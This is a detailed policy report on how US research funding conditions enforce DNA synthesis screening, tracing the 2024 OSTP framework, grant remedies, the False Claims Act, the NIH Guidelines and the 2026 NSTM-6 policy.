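# Research funding conditions as a way to enforce DNA synthesis screening and verified access to AI

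## How research funders set rules for the people they pay

DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for custom-made DNA, and the people who place them, to prevent easy access to the genetic material of dangerous pathogens. No US statute requires DNA makers to screen, so the federal government has used its research grants instead. In 2024 it told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a rewrite of that rule in May 2025, and the White House issued a stricter replacement on 5 November 2026. Such rules are called funding conditions. A researcher or institution accepts them in order to receive a grant, and the funder enforces them through its control of the money.

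AI developers have begun to check the biologists who use some of their models, and a funder could in principle also make such checks a condition of its grants. The effect of that condition would depend mainly on whom the grant binds and what the funder can do to someone who ignores its terms.

### What suppliers and developers check

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, whose order carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. RNA is a close relative, and "nucleic acid" covers both. Synthesizing DNA means building the chain chemically from a sequence on a computer, without copying it from an organism. Laboratories have long ordered synthetic DNA online, and *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) describes how the sequences grew long enough for scientists to assemble them into genes and even whole bacterial and viral genomes. Some laboratories can now make their own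 DNA with machines called benchtop synthesizers. Concern about misuse predates these machines. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis.

Suppliers screen orders with software that compares short stretches of each order with sequences of concern, meaning DNA or RNA that contributes to a dangerous pathogen's or toxin's ability to do harm. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), an office of the US health department, describes how the federal advice changed. In 2010 the department recommended looking for matches of 200 base pairs or longer with agents on government control lists. Its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023)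 cut the length to 50 nucleotides, added single-stranded DNA and RNA, and extended the search to harmful sequences from unlisted organisms. Checking shorter stretches makes it harder to hide a dangerous fragment inside an innocent order, but it also produces more chance matches with harmless DNA. Under the 2024 rule, a company could exempt sequences that match but pose no known risk, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained to suppliers.

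Vaccine researchers routinely order pieces of pathogens, so a match alone doesn't show that a buyer intends harm. In customer screening, the supplier therefore checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. The health department also advises buyers who pass on a sequence of concern to verify the recipient and keep records of the transfer. Benchtop synthesizers let users make DNA without placing an order, so the department recommends that manufacturers vet buyers of the machines and identify sequences of concern before the machines make them.

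Verified access applies customer screening to AI tools. The developer keeps a model, or a less restricted version of one, on its own servers and opens it only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Unlike a DNA supplier, which loses control of its product once it ships, the developer can keep monitoring how a customer uses the model and can close the account. This does not work for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's knowledge.

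### Regulating the seller or binding the buyer

A government can pass a law requiring every DNA synthesis company to screen. Senator Tom Cotton introduced such a bill, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. According to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. This duty would apply to the seller regardless of who the buyer was.

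A grant condition restricts which DNA suppliers federally funded laboratories may use. A supplier that refuses to screen orders commits no offence and pays no fine, but it loses those laboratories' business.

Funding conditions are a weaker tool than direct regulation, and agencies use them mostly because their legal power is limited. A federal agency can give orders to a private company only if Congress has authorized it to. Congress has provided for controls on who may possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins, but it has not required DNA companies to screen. Agencies can, however, set the terms of their own grants, within constitutional limits. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists limited jurisdiction and congressional gridlock among the obstacles to screening policy, and recommends federal purchasing requirements as one way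 to get enforceable rules. Voluntary screening had also been tried for years. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol for its members. Federal guidance followed a year later and stayed voluntary until the 2024 rule.

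Supporters of the buyer's route also expect it to increase screening beyond the orders it covers, because a supplier that must screen for its federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen for everybody. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, relies on this effect in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), where it argues for extending the condition to federally funded work in biomanufacturing, industrial biotechnology and agriculture to influence more of the market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, is more guarded in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, where it argues that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone, but suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. This caution seems right,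 because the condition's influence on a company depends on how much of its revenue comes from federal grantees, and for some companies that will be close to nothing.

The other weakness is that a new administration can remove the conditions its predecessor attached to grants. The 2024 rule was barely a year old when the order came to rewrite it. ARI asks Congress to put the condition into statute so that companies do not invest in screening to meet a requirement that then disappears.

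### From the White House to the laboratory

A funding condition passes through several intermediaries before it reaches a scientist. The Department of Energy, which funds a good deal of biology, clearly documented this process in a letter to its grants officers, *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. The order also directed every agency that funds life-science research to require funding recipients to buy synthetic nucleic acids from companies that follow the framework. OSTP released the framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Both documents were instructions to agencies and did not themselves bind universities.

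On 22 November 2024 the Department of Energy turned those instructions into grant language. Its letter required grants officers to insert one block of text into notices of funding opportunities, which publicly invite applications, and another into the awards themselves. The award text creates the legal duty, because the recipient accepts it along with the money. It requires recipients to get synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from companies that attest to implementing the framework. A company could post the attestation publicly or send it to the grants officer and the recipient, and it had to be signed by someone authorized to answer for the company. The requirement was to apply to sequences of 200 nucleotides or more within 30 days, and to sequences of 50 or more by 13 October 2026.

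A federal research grant usually goes to an institution, not to the scientist who wrote the proposal. A university therefore has to turn the award term into something its laboratories will follow, such as a purchasing rule or a list of approved vendors. The laboratories themselves had little to do. *Customers* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for buyers, said one way to comply was to check a supplier's website for its self-attestation, the supplier's own statement that it follows the rules. Nobody outside the company had to confirm that the statement was true.

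A university that wins a large grant often passes part of it to a partner, called a subrecipient, which has no direct agreement with the agency. The Energy Department covered subrecipients through what grants officers call flow-down. The main recipient must include the substance of the condition in every subaward that may involve buying synthetic DNA or a benchtop machine. The flow-down requirement must be included too, so a subrecipient that passes money further must also pass on the condition.

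This copying can introduce inconsistencies. The guide for buyers listed 26 April 2025 as the date when funding agencies would begin requiring compliant purchases, but the Energy Department's letter had started its own 30-day period five months earlier. A university with grants from both the Energy Department and another agency could have faced the same requirement from different dates.

### What a funder can do about a breach

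The penalties for ignoring an award term are mostly the same whatever the term concerns. They stand in Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 200, the common rulebook for federal grants, in a section on *Remedies for noncompliance*. The agency can begin by placing specific conditions on the recipient, for instance extra reporting. If it decides that these will not cure the problem, it may do one or more of the following:

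- withhold payments until the recipient corrects the fault;
- disallow costs, which means refusing to pay for all or part of the activity in question, so that the institution bears the expense;
- suspend or terminate the award, in part or in whole;
- start proceedings for suspension or debarment, which can make a person or institution ineligible for federal awards generally;
- withhold further funds for the project or programme;
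- pursue any other remedy the law allows.

An institution that passes money on has nearly the same powers over its subrecipients, but it can only recommend that the agency debar them. The use of all these powers is discretionary. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 on DNA from a company that does not screen. Disallowing the $300 will deter nobody, and an official will hesitate to end a five-year project over it. Two policies from 2026 deter institutions more strongly by specifying a heavy penalty in advance. The November policy on DNA purchases provides for up to five years of ineligibility, as NTI notes. A July policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous does the same, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

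Funding recipients can also face liability under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to combat fraud by Civil War contractors, according to the Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act* (2025). The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or uses a false statement material to such a claim, so a university that certifies compliance with its award terms while its laboratories ignore them may be liable. The U.S. Code's *False claims* defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. A statement is "material" if it tends to influence payment or could do so. The offender owes three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty, though a court may reduce the multiple to two if the offender reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it,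 before any case or known investigation has begun, and cooperates fully. Private citizens can sue in the government's name. They file in secret, the government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, and a successful whistleblower may keep part of the proceeds. In one $13 million settlement, the whistleblower's share was $2.35 million, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026).

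Whistleblowers matter for a purchasing rule because laboratory managers see DNA orders that grants officers do not. But the False Claims Act is poorly suited to a system in which suppliers attest to their own compliance. If a supplier's statement proves untrue, a laboratory that relied on it in good faith has not knowingly made a false statement. The supplier might be liable, since the Act also covers those who cause a false claim, but the government would have to connect the supplier's lie to a claim made under the laboratory's grant.

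The right of private citizens to bring these suits is under challenge. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) describes a Florida case in which a district judge ruled that such suits are unconstitutional because whistleblowers exercise federal power without a proper appointment. The Eleventh Circuit reversed her ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent two other constitutional arguments back to her court, and the law firm expects the Supreme Court to take up the issue. If the courts ended these suits, the Justice Department could still sue, but it would have to find the violations itself.

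### The NIH Guidelines and the rest of the institution

The oldest funding condition in this area is a set of guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, issued the guidelines in 1976. The current version also covers chemically synthesized DNA and RNA. NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as "a term and condition of award", which makes them the same kind of legal requirement as the rule on buying DNA.

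NIH's rules require an institution to set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews experiments to check that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. The institution must register the committee with NIH and report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately for some exposures. Since June 2025 it has also had to post the minutes of new meetings on a public website.

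The scope of the NIH Guidelines matters most for other funding conditions. The current text of NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* applies to all such research "conducted at or sponsored by" an organisation that receives NIH support for this type of work, whether or not NIH pays for the particular project. So if one team at a university has an NIH grant to engineer a virus, a colleague who engineers yeast with a charity's money must follow the Guidelines too. NIH tells researchers in a brochure that they must comply even if it does not fund their own projects. An NIH grant for other kinds of work, such as a survey of patients, would not bring the university's yeast research under the Guidelines.

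The penalties also apply across the organisation. NIH may suspend or terminate an award for recombinant research there, or require its prior approval for any or all recombinant projects. Under that wording, a researcher can lose an NIH grant because of carelessness in a colleague's charity-funded laboratory, so the university has a reason to supervise both laboratories.

The Energy Department's letter is narrower and focuses on synthetic DNA and equipment bought with federal life-sciences funding. A laboratory with federal and private accounts could charge a doubtful order to the private one and store the material alongside its federally funded material. The NIH approach removes that option within an institution that takes NIH money, but it doesn't apply to companies or private laboratories that take none. The Guidelines also did little about suppliers. They governed how researchers handled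 recombinant DNA, and The Scientist points out that the synthesis companies had no federal guidance of their own when they formed their consortium.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August with comments due by 19 October, proposes replacing the Guidelines with a policy that covers biohazards in general and sets lighter rules for low-risk work. Compliance would remain a condition of award for NIH-supported institutions. Today an institution registers its committee and files annual updates. Under the new policy, an authorised official would sign a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. The signed assurance would also give courts a more definite statement to test in a False Claims Act case. The July policy on dangerous pathogen research also widens oversight somewhat, since Mondaq reports that institutions will have to monitor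 certain research that federal money does not pay for.

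## The 2024 US framework for DNA synthesis screening

Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the 2024 framework addressed the companies that sell synthetic DNA. It took much of its content from voluntary rules that the health department and the industry had already written.

### Voluntary guidance and a Californian purchasing rule

The Department of Health and Human Services published its first draft guidance for DNA suppliers, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, on 27 November 2009 and a final version in October 2010. The department wanted to reduce the risk that people with ill intent would exploit commercial synthesis. The draft covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies sell most genes.

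By then members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium had their own protocol, which they updated in 2017. According to The Scientist, it committed them to screen sequences and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to the authorities. These commitments closely resemble the duties the White House set in 2024, but they were voluntary, so a company that disliked the cost could choose not to join.

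The department rewrote its guidance in October 2023, partly because advances in technology had made the focus on double-stranded DNA outdated. It explained in the Federal Register (2023) that laboratories can convert RNA into DNA and back, so all types of synthetic genetic material now needed equal care. Benchtop synthesizers had also become more common.

California had meanwhile tried to make screening compulsory. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026), a 2020 bill to set up state certification of suppliers died in committee. In 2021, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required suppliers to join the consortium or show the state that their screening was at least as strong. He objected to how the bill funded the programme and questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem. The legislature then shifted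 its focus from suppliers to two very large buyers, the California State University and the University of California.

In March, the new bill, AB 1963, would have allowed California State University campuses to buy gene synthesis products and equipment only from consortium members, starting on 1 January 2023, according to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *AB 1963* (2022). The version that Newsom signed in August is much weaker. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1963* (2022) requires the California State University to write guidance on buying from suppliers who prevent misuse, and to consider including the consortium's criteria. The legislature only "requested" that the University of California do the same. The act contains no penalty, and it does not forbid laboratories to buy from suppliers that don't screen.

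Both universities issued guidance in April 2023. The University of California's *Guidance on Purchasing Gene Synthesis Equipment or Products* comes with a webinar for researchers, laboratory managers and procurement staff, and a dashboard that lists suppliers and their status under the act. The guidance also had a sample attestation form, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. So California's public universities had a form for suppliers' own statements a year before the federal government asked for them. The federal framework did not provide for a shared list of suppliers like the one on the dashboard.

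### What suppliers had to do

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, supplied the instruction to write a federal rule. The framework that OSTP (2024) released on 29 April 2024 named six things that a supplier had to do if it wanted to sell to federally funded life scientists:

- attest that it follows the framework, either on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency;
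- screen orders for sequences of concern;
- check the legitimacy of anyone who orders such a sequence or a benchtop synthesizer;
- report orders that may be illegitimate;
- keep screening records for at least three years;
- protect its computer systems, and its customers' identities and proprietary information.

For the first two and a half years, a sequence counted as "of concern" if its best match belonged to an organism or toxin on a federal control list. OSTP used the list of Biological Select Agents and Toxins, which covers the pathogens and toxins under the tightest federal control, and, for international orders, the Commerce Control List, which governs exports. A sequence did not count if it was also found in an unlisted organism. Without this exception, suppliers would have had to investigate many innocent orders, because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless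 ones.

Suppliers could buy screening software, write their own or use an open-source program. OSTP wanted them to apply standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, "where available", but NIST was still developing them. NIST worked on standards and compliance resources with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). EBRC's report on the subject, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), came out ten months after the framework.

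When the software found a sequence of concern, the supplier had to check that the customer had a legitimate need for the material and a link to a legitimate institution, and that the institution had proper legal standing and a reason to use synthetic DNA. The supplier also had to ask whether the customer would pass the material to anyone else, and assess that person too. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists warning signs from the health department's guidance, such as a customer who wants delivery to a home address, offers to pay more than the usual price or asks for a false description on the package. A supplier that decided not to fill an order was to report it to the relevant authorities, which could include the FBI. The FBI has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each of its 56 field offices.

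OSTP told manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers to vet buyers, to track machines that passed to new users, and to sell the special chemicals the machines need only to legitimate customers. A manufacturer that controls the supply of these chemicals keeps some influence over a machine it sold years ago, and the rule on chemicals applied even to people who had bought their machine before the framework existed.

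OSTP applied the term "supplier" to contract research organisations, cloud laboratories (which run experiments remotely for clients) and university core facilities that make DNA as a service for other scientists, as well as to commercial DNA companies. A university could therefore be both a buyer and a supplier, and as a supplier it would have to write its own attestation.

OSTP postponed the harder technical demands until 13 October 2026, three years after the health department's guidance.

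| | Before 13 October 2026 | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stretch compared | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Best match to an organism or toxin on a federal control list | Also other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Orders split into short pieces | No duty to detect them | Duty to detect pieces that one customer could join into a sequence of concern |
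| Benchtop synthesizers | Manufacturer vets the buyer | Machine also screens each sequence before making it |

The demand on unlisted sequences was less firm. Suppliers only had to "make efforts" to put a mechanism in place, because no agreed list of such sequences existed. An interagency group was to assess the science before the date arrived and recommend any necessary changes.

### The buyer's duty and the September revision

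Grantees had a single duty, to buy from suppliers and manufacturers that had attested. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Customers* notes that this duty also applied to laboratories outside the United States using US life-science funding. The head of a funding agency could grant exceptions case by case for health or national security reasons, after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

OSTP applied the framework to purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA "containing any synthetic SOC" (sequence of concern). Read literally, this wording would let a laboratory buy harmless genes from any supplier, but often nobody knows whether an order contains a sequence of concern until a supplier has screened it. The Department of Energy avoided this problem by covering all synthetic DNA and RNA in its award term.

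Executive Order 14110 gave funding agencies 180 days to impose the requirement, which would have made the deadline 26 October 2024. In September, OSTP revised the framework and gave researchers and institutions a grace period until April 2025. It also tightened the attestation. Someone with authority to answer for the company now had to sign it, and the company had to name a contact, renew the attestation by 1 January each year and commit to telling customers if it stopped complying.

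OSTP also changed customer screening by requiring suppliers to identify the customer for every order, including harmless ones. The fuller check on whether the customer had a legitimate use was still required only for orders containing sequences of concern that the supplier could not exempt as harmless.

### A 900-nucleotide order in spring 2025

Suppose a university laboratory wins an Energy Department grant in early 2025 that includes the department's award term. On 28 April, two days after the general start date, the laboratory manager orders a 900-nucleotide gene.

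The laboratory manager begins by looking for the supplier's attestation on its website, or asks the company for a copy. Twist Bioscience (2024), a large American supplier, published one, signed by its chief executive, in September 2024. Twist commits to notifying federally funded customers and agencies within 72 hours if its status changes, provided it had sent them an attestation. Once the manager has found a statement like this, the laboratory has met its duty under the framework.

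The supplier then confirms her identity and runs the sequence through its software. If the software moves along one nucleotide at a time, it checks 701 overlapping stretches of 200 nucleotides in a 900-nucleotide gene. It also has to examine the protein the gene would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Cells read DNA in groups of three nucleotides, so a double-stranded gene has six possible readings, three on each strand, and the supplier should check them all.

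If the gene comes from a harmless soil bacterium, the search will probably find nothing and the company will ship the order without asking what it is for. If the gene encodes a surface protein of a listed virus, which a vaccine group might well need, the company has to verify the manager, her university and the purpose of the work. It ships the gene if the answers are satisfactory, and otherwise refuses the order and reports it. Either way, it keeps the records for three years.

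No outsider has to test whether the supplier's software would recognise the viral gene, or whether its staff ask any questions when it does. The Energy Department never sees the order, and a supplier that posts its attestation online need not send the department a copy. Nobody has to compare the order with what the same customer has bought elsewhere. OSTP acknowledged this last gap, noting that suppliers' retained records might help to identify people who order parts of a dangerous sequence from several companies, and that such work might become part of future standards.

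It's also unclear whether the federal condition applies if the manager charges the gene to a private foundation's grant. In its FAQ, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said it expected agencies to clarify this on or after 26 April 2025, and advised laboratories with federal life-science funding to use attesting suppliers for all orders in the meantime. It also warned that agencies might treat existing grants differently from new applications. A laboratory with a 2023 award might therefore not have been subject to the condition.

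### Who attested, and what universities told their scientists

OSTP set up no central register of suppliers that attested, so their number is hard to establish. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* at one stage named five: BioMatik, Gene Universal, Sierra Biosystems and Twist Bioscience in the United States, and metabion in Germany. The center did not verify the companies' statements or claim that the list was complete, and it said more names would follow.

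At least three other companies published statements. In a one-paragraph *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, Molecular Assemblies "self-attests" to complying and agrees to report any changes promptly. Biosynthesis put a statement about the framework on its website, and Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron published an attestation that it accompanied with a note of its membership in the industry consortium. That makes eight known companies, and the true number is probably higher. Supporters of a California screening bill claimed in a 2026 letter to legislators that "many firms" already followed the framework, but the passage quoted in the committee's analysis gives no figure.

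Universities mostly passed the duty to individual scientists. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* holds principal investigators (the scientists who lead funded projects) and anyone who has synthesis equipment responsible for compliance. Rutgers told researchers to ask their funding agencies which suppliers had attested, although OSTP had not instructed agencies to publish such a list. It also required every vendor to pass the university's existing risk assessment and strongly recommended buying from members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

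This recommendation shows how a university might reinterpret a federal condition to make it usable. Consortium membership is easy to look up, and members have at least agreed to a common protocol. But the Energy Department's award term requires recipients to buy from companies that have attested, whether or not those companies belong to the consortium. A Rutgers scientist who followed the recommendation without looking for an attestation could have broken the rule even while buying from a careful supplier.

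Universities were also inconsistent about the dates. Rutgers gave 26 April 2025 as the start of the suppliers' duties but listed the framework as effective on 29 April. The University of Central Florida's notice, *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, also gives 29 April. The three-day gap is harmless in itself, but it suggests that compliance offices were working from summaries rather than the terms of particular awards.

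Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, so a companion letter from the Department of Energy (2024) put nearly the same clause into their contracts and again required them to pass it on to subcontractors. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a physics and biology centre in New York State, still had the clause on its website in November 2025.

### The order to replace it

The framework lost its original legal basis before most grantees had to comply. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of his inauguration on 20 January 2025, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes. The revocation ended the order's instruction to agencies but did not cancel what they had already done. OSTP's framework stayed online, and the Johns Hopkins center pointed to documents from NIH and the Energy Department that confirmed the funding requirement.

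The start date therefore remained 26 April. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order got most of its attention for restricting experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but it also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. In the passage Rutgers quotes, Trump wanted the new version to take a "commonsense approach" while still encouraging comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening.

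The order kept the link between screening and federal funding and added heavier penalties. The new framework had to include the order's enforcement terms, under which a recipient agrees that its compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording is aimed at the False Claims Act, because the government would otherwise have to prove materiality in court. An agency could also attribute a scientist's violation to the institution, revoke current funding immediately and bar the offender from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The 2024 framework had named no penalty for either side, leaving agencies to rely on the general remedies in the federal grant rules.

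Trump also asked for a strategy, within 180 days, on research done without federal funding. It was to include ways to achieve screening in those settings and propose legislation wherever the government lacked authority to act. ARI welcomed this in July 2025 but urged OSTP to approach Congress earlier, because only Congress could give agencies clear authority over suppliers and the makers of benchtop machines.

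In the same month the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for the whole government. Its biosecurity section calls for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that have robust screening and customer verification, and for the government to enforce this instead of relying on voluntary attestation. Applying the condition to the whole institution would partly close the gap over private accounts, since it would cover orders regardless of which funds paid for them. The White House also proposed that suppliers share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers, which would begin to address the problem of orders split among several companies.

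### Whether the old duties still applied

The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025, but OSTP did not issue the replacement until 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. In the meantime, a scientist looking for the current rule would have found confusing information. The health department's page about the framework carried a notice that agencies "will revise or replace" it, which ASPR still had up in September 2026. A month later, a legal commentary treated the 13 October date for 50-nucleotide screening as still in effect.

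These two signals are compatible. The promise to replace the 2024 framework did not suspend it, and Trump's order had not rescinded it. In any case, grantees were bound by the terms of their awards, so the agencies' own notices are the best evidence of what was required.

The Energy Department's requirement fairly clearly stayed in force during the wait. Its letter to grants officers remains in effect "until superseded or canceled", and the department still had the accompanying notice on its website in March 2026. The award term names the 2024 framework and does not depend on the executive order behind it, so a recipient that had accepted the term still had to buy from attesting suppliers.

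NIH's position is less clear. Two days after Trump's order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's earlier notice on the oversight of dangerous pathogen research and stopped accepting some applications, but it did not mention synthesis screening. Because NIH was quick to cancel a policy that the order had displaced, its silence on the screening condition suggests that it left the condition in place. Still, a university lawyer could reasonably have wanted explicit confirmation.

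So the 2024 duties probably continued to bind grantees whose awards contained them. They may have had little practical effect, because officials had little reason to pursue a laboratory over a rule that the White House had already decided to replace.

The October 2026 change to 50-nucleotide screening was weaker still. The Energy Department had written the date into its letter, so its grants officers needed no new instruction. But laboratories only had to find a supplier's attestation, and one from 2025 or early 2026 would not show whether the supplier had since moved to 50 nucleotides. Suppliers had to renew their attestations by 1 January, so many laboratories might not have seen a new one until 2027. A supplier that missed the October date was supposed to tell its customers, but nobody outside the company was checking. The replacement policy arrived 23 days after the change took effect.

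The June 2026 text of California's AB 1864 made the September 2024 version of the framework binding on suppliers that make or sell DNA in the state. The bill became law on 30 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026).

### Did self-attestation achieve anything?

Critics of the 2024 framework focused on its reliance on suppliers' unverified attestations. ARI asked OSTP to have third parties test suppliers' screening, and the AI Action Plan calls for enforcement for a similar reason. A company that signs an attestation can sell to federally funded customers whether or not its screening works. Careful screening requires paying for software and for staff to follow up matches, so a company that signs the same attestation but screens carelessly can charge less. In tests of supplier screening, some companies filled orders they should have stopped.

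Self-attestation can be defended as a sensible first step. OSTP presented it as something to build on, and promised to explore independent audits and update the framework as technology advanced. NIST had not finished its standards in April 2024, so auditors would have had no agreed test to apply. If OSTP had required certification from the start, laboratories might have had no approved supplier to buy from, and agencies would have had to delay the rule or grant exemptions. The signature requirement that OSTP added in September also has some value, because it gives investigators a dated statement and the name of the person who signed it if a company turns out not to have screened orders as it claimed.

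There is little evidence, however, that attestation changed what suppliers did. Eight companies are known to have signed, and at least one of them, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, already belonged to a consortium whose members screen. For such companies, the attestation mostly recorded an existing practice. The best evidence of a change would be companies that screened poorly or not at all before 2024 and improved to keep their federally funded customers. There may have been some, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of suppliers before and after the rule.

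The critics argue convincingly that the framework could not distinguish good screening from bad, because it accepted a company's word. They are less convincing when they imply that attestation was worthless, since it gave agencies a working award term and introduced laboratories to the idea of checking their suppliers. As a first step, the framework also needed a prompt successor, and the long wait for one did real damage. In early 2026, a supplier deciding whether to rebuild its software for 50-nucleotide screening faced a deadline in a document that the White House had promised to replace six months earlier. Its managers could reasonably have waited for the new policy before spending the money.

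## The November 2026 policy that replaced the framework

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, numbered NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. Like the 2024 framework, it regulates buyers through their research funding. Institutions with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved companies. The main change is that suppliers can no longer qualify by publishing a statement about themselves. Instead, the government will test their screening and keep a list of companies that meet its requirements.

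Phie Jacobs covered the policy for *Science*, and Homeland Security Newswire (2026) summarizes the story as "tempered praise from biosecurity experts". 王方's retelling for a Chinese newspaper describes a voluntary practice that has become a hard requirement. This is true of the suppliers' screening, which nobody outside the companies had to check, but less true of the buyers, because laboratories whose grants carried the Energy Department's 2024 term already had to use suppliers that had attested.

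### Screeners, suppliers and buyers

Under the old framework, a supplier chose its own screening software and vouched for the result. NSTM-6 separates screening from supply. A "screener" examines the sequence, and NIST, the federal measurement agency, verifies that the screener meets federal standards. The supplier deals with the customer and makes the DNA. The buyer must use a company that the government recognises as an Adherent Supplier.

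To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a verified screener, according to NTI. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, up from three. The records include dealings with customers as well as screening results, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide from the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. Many grants run for five years or less, so if a dangerous virus turned up after a project had ended, investigators could still find out who had ordered parts of it.

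Suppliers, machine manufacturers and outside vendors can meet the requirements individually or jointly, depending on their role, so a small DNA company could presumably hire a specialist screener instead of building its own software. In August, Hopkins had recommended expanding the American third-party screening industry, and NSTM-6 should bring that industry customers. She also lists regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, as a policy challenge. The risk is real here because NIST will need advice from the firms that know most about screening, and some of them will be selling the service that NIST verifies.

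The Department of Health and Human Services will maintain the public list of Adherent Suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture. This will make compliance easier for universities, which had to interpret the 2024 framework themselves and sometimes got it wrong. Wayne State University's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis* page, for instance, gave 13 October 2025 as the start date for 50-nucleotide screening, a year too early. A purchasing office can copy a federal list into its ordering system and block every company that isn't on it. Laboratories that buy from unlisted companies will also find it harder to plead ignorance.

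NSTM-6 also changes who receives reports of suspicious orders. In 2024, OSTP asked suppliers to report an order if they decided not to fill it. Now verified screeners will send reports of flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve. A company that wants the sale will find it harder to ignore a match. But many reports will concern innocent work, such as vaccine research. NIST is to standardise reporting procedures and timelines, and it will have to keep the FBI from receiving more reports than its agents can read.

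Outside screeners might also help detect customers who split a dangerous sequence among several companies. A screener that works for four suppliers could notice one person buying different parts from each. But screeners would need permission to combine their clients' orders, and DNA companies guard their customers' designs closely.

### What NIST has to build

NIST already had a programme on synthetic DNA. The agency's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes the technology as fundamental to American biotechnology but open to accidental and deliberate misuse. NSTM-6 makes NIST responsible for most of the technical system. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, verify the screeners, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.

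NIST will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers by attacking their systems to find weaknesses. A tester might send a disguised toxin gene to a screener to see if the software catches it, or place an order under a false identity to see if the supplier's staff ask questions. The software is easier to assess, since NIST can run the same sequences through every screener and count the misses. Customer checks are harder to assess because they depend on human judgement, and a test order shows only how the employee who handled it responded.

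NIST's hardest task may be deciding what counts as a sequence of concern. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were due to start screening on 13 October 2026 for any sequence that could do harm, not only those that match a listed pathogen. Eleven days before that deadline, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described this as a shift from resemblance to function and pointed out that the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised.

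In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a company that makes synthetic DNA, warns that AI can now redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. He expects this to make conventional screening less reliable, and concludes that the industry needs both better screening technology and mandatory participation.

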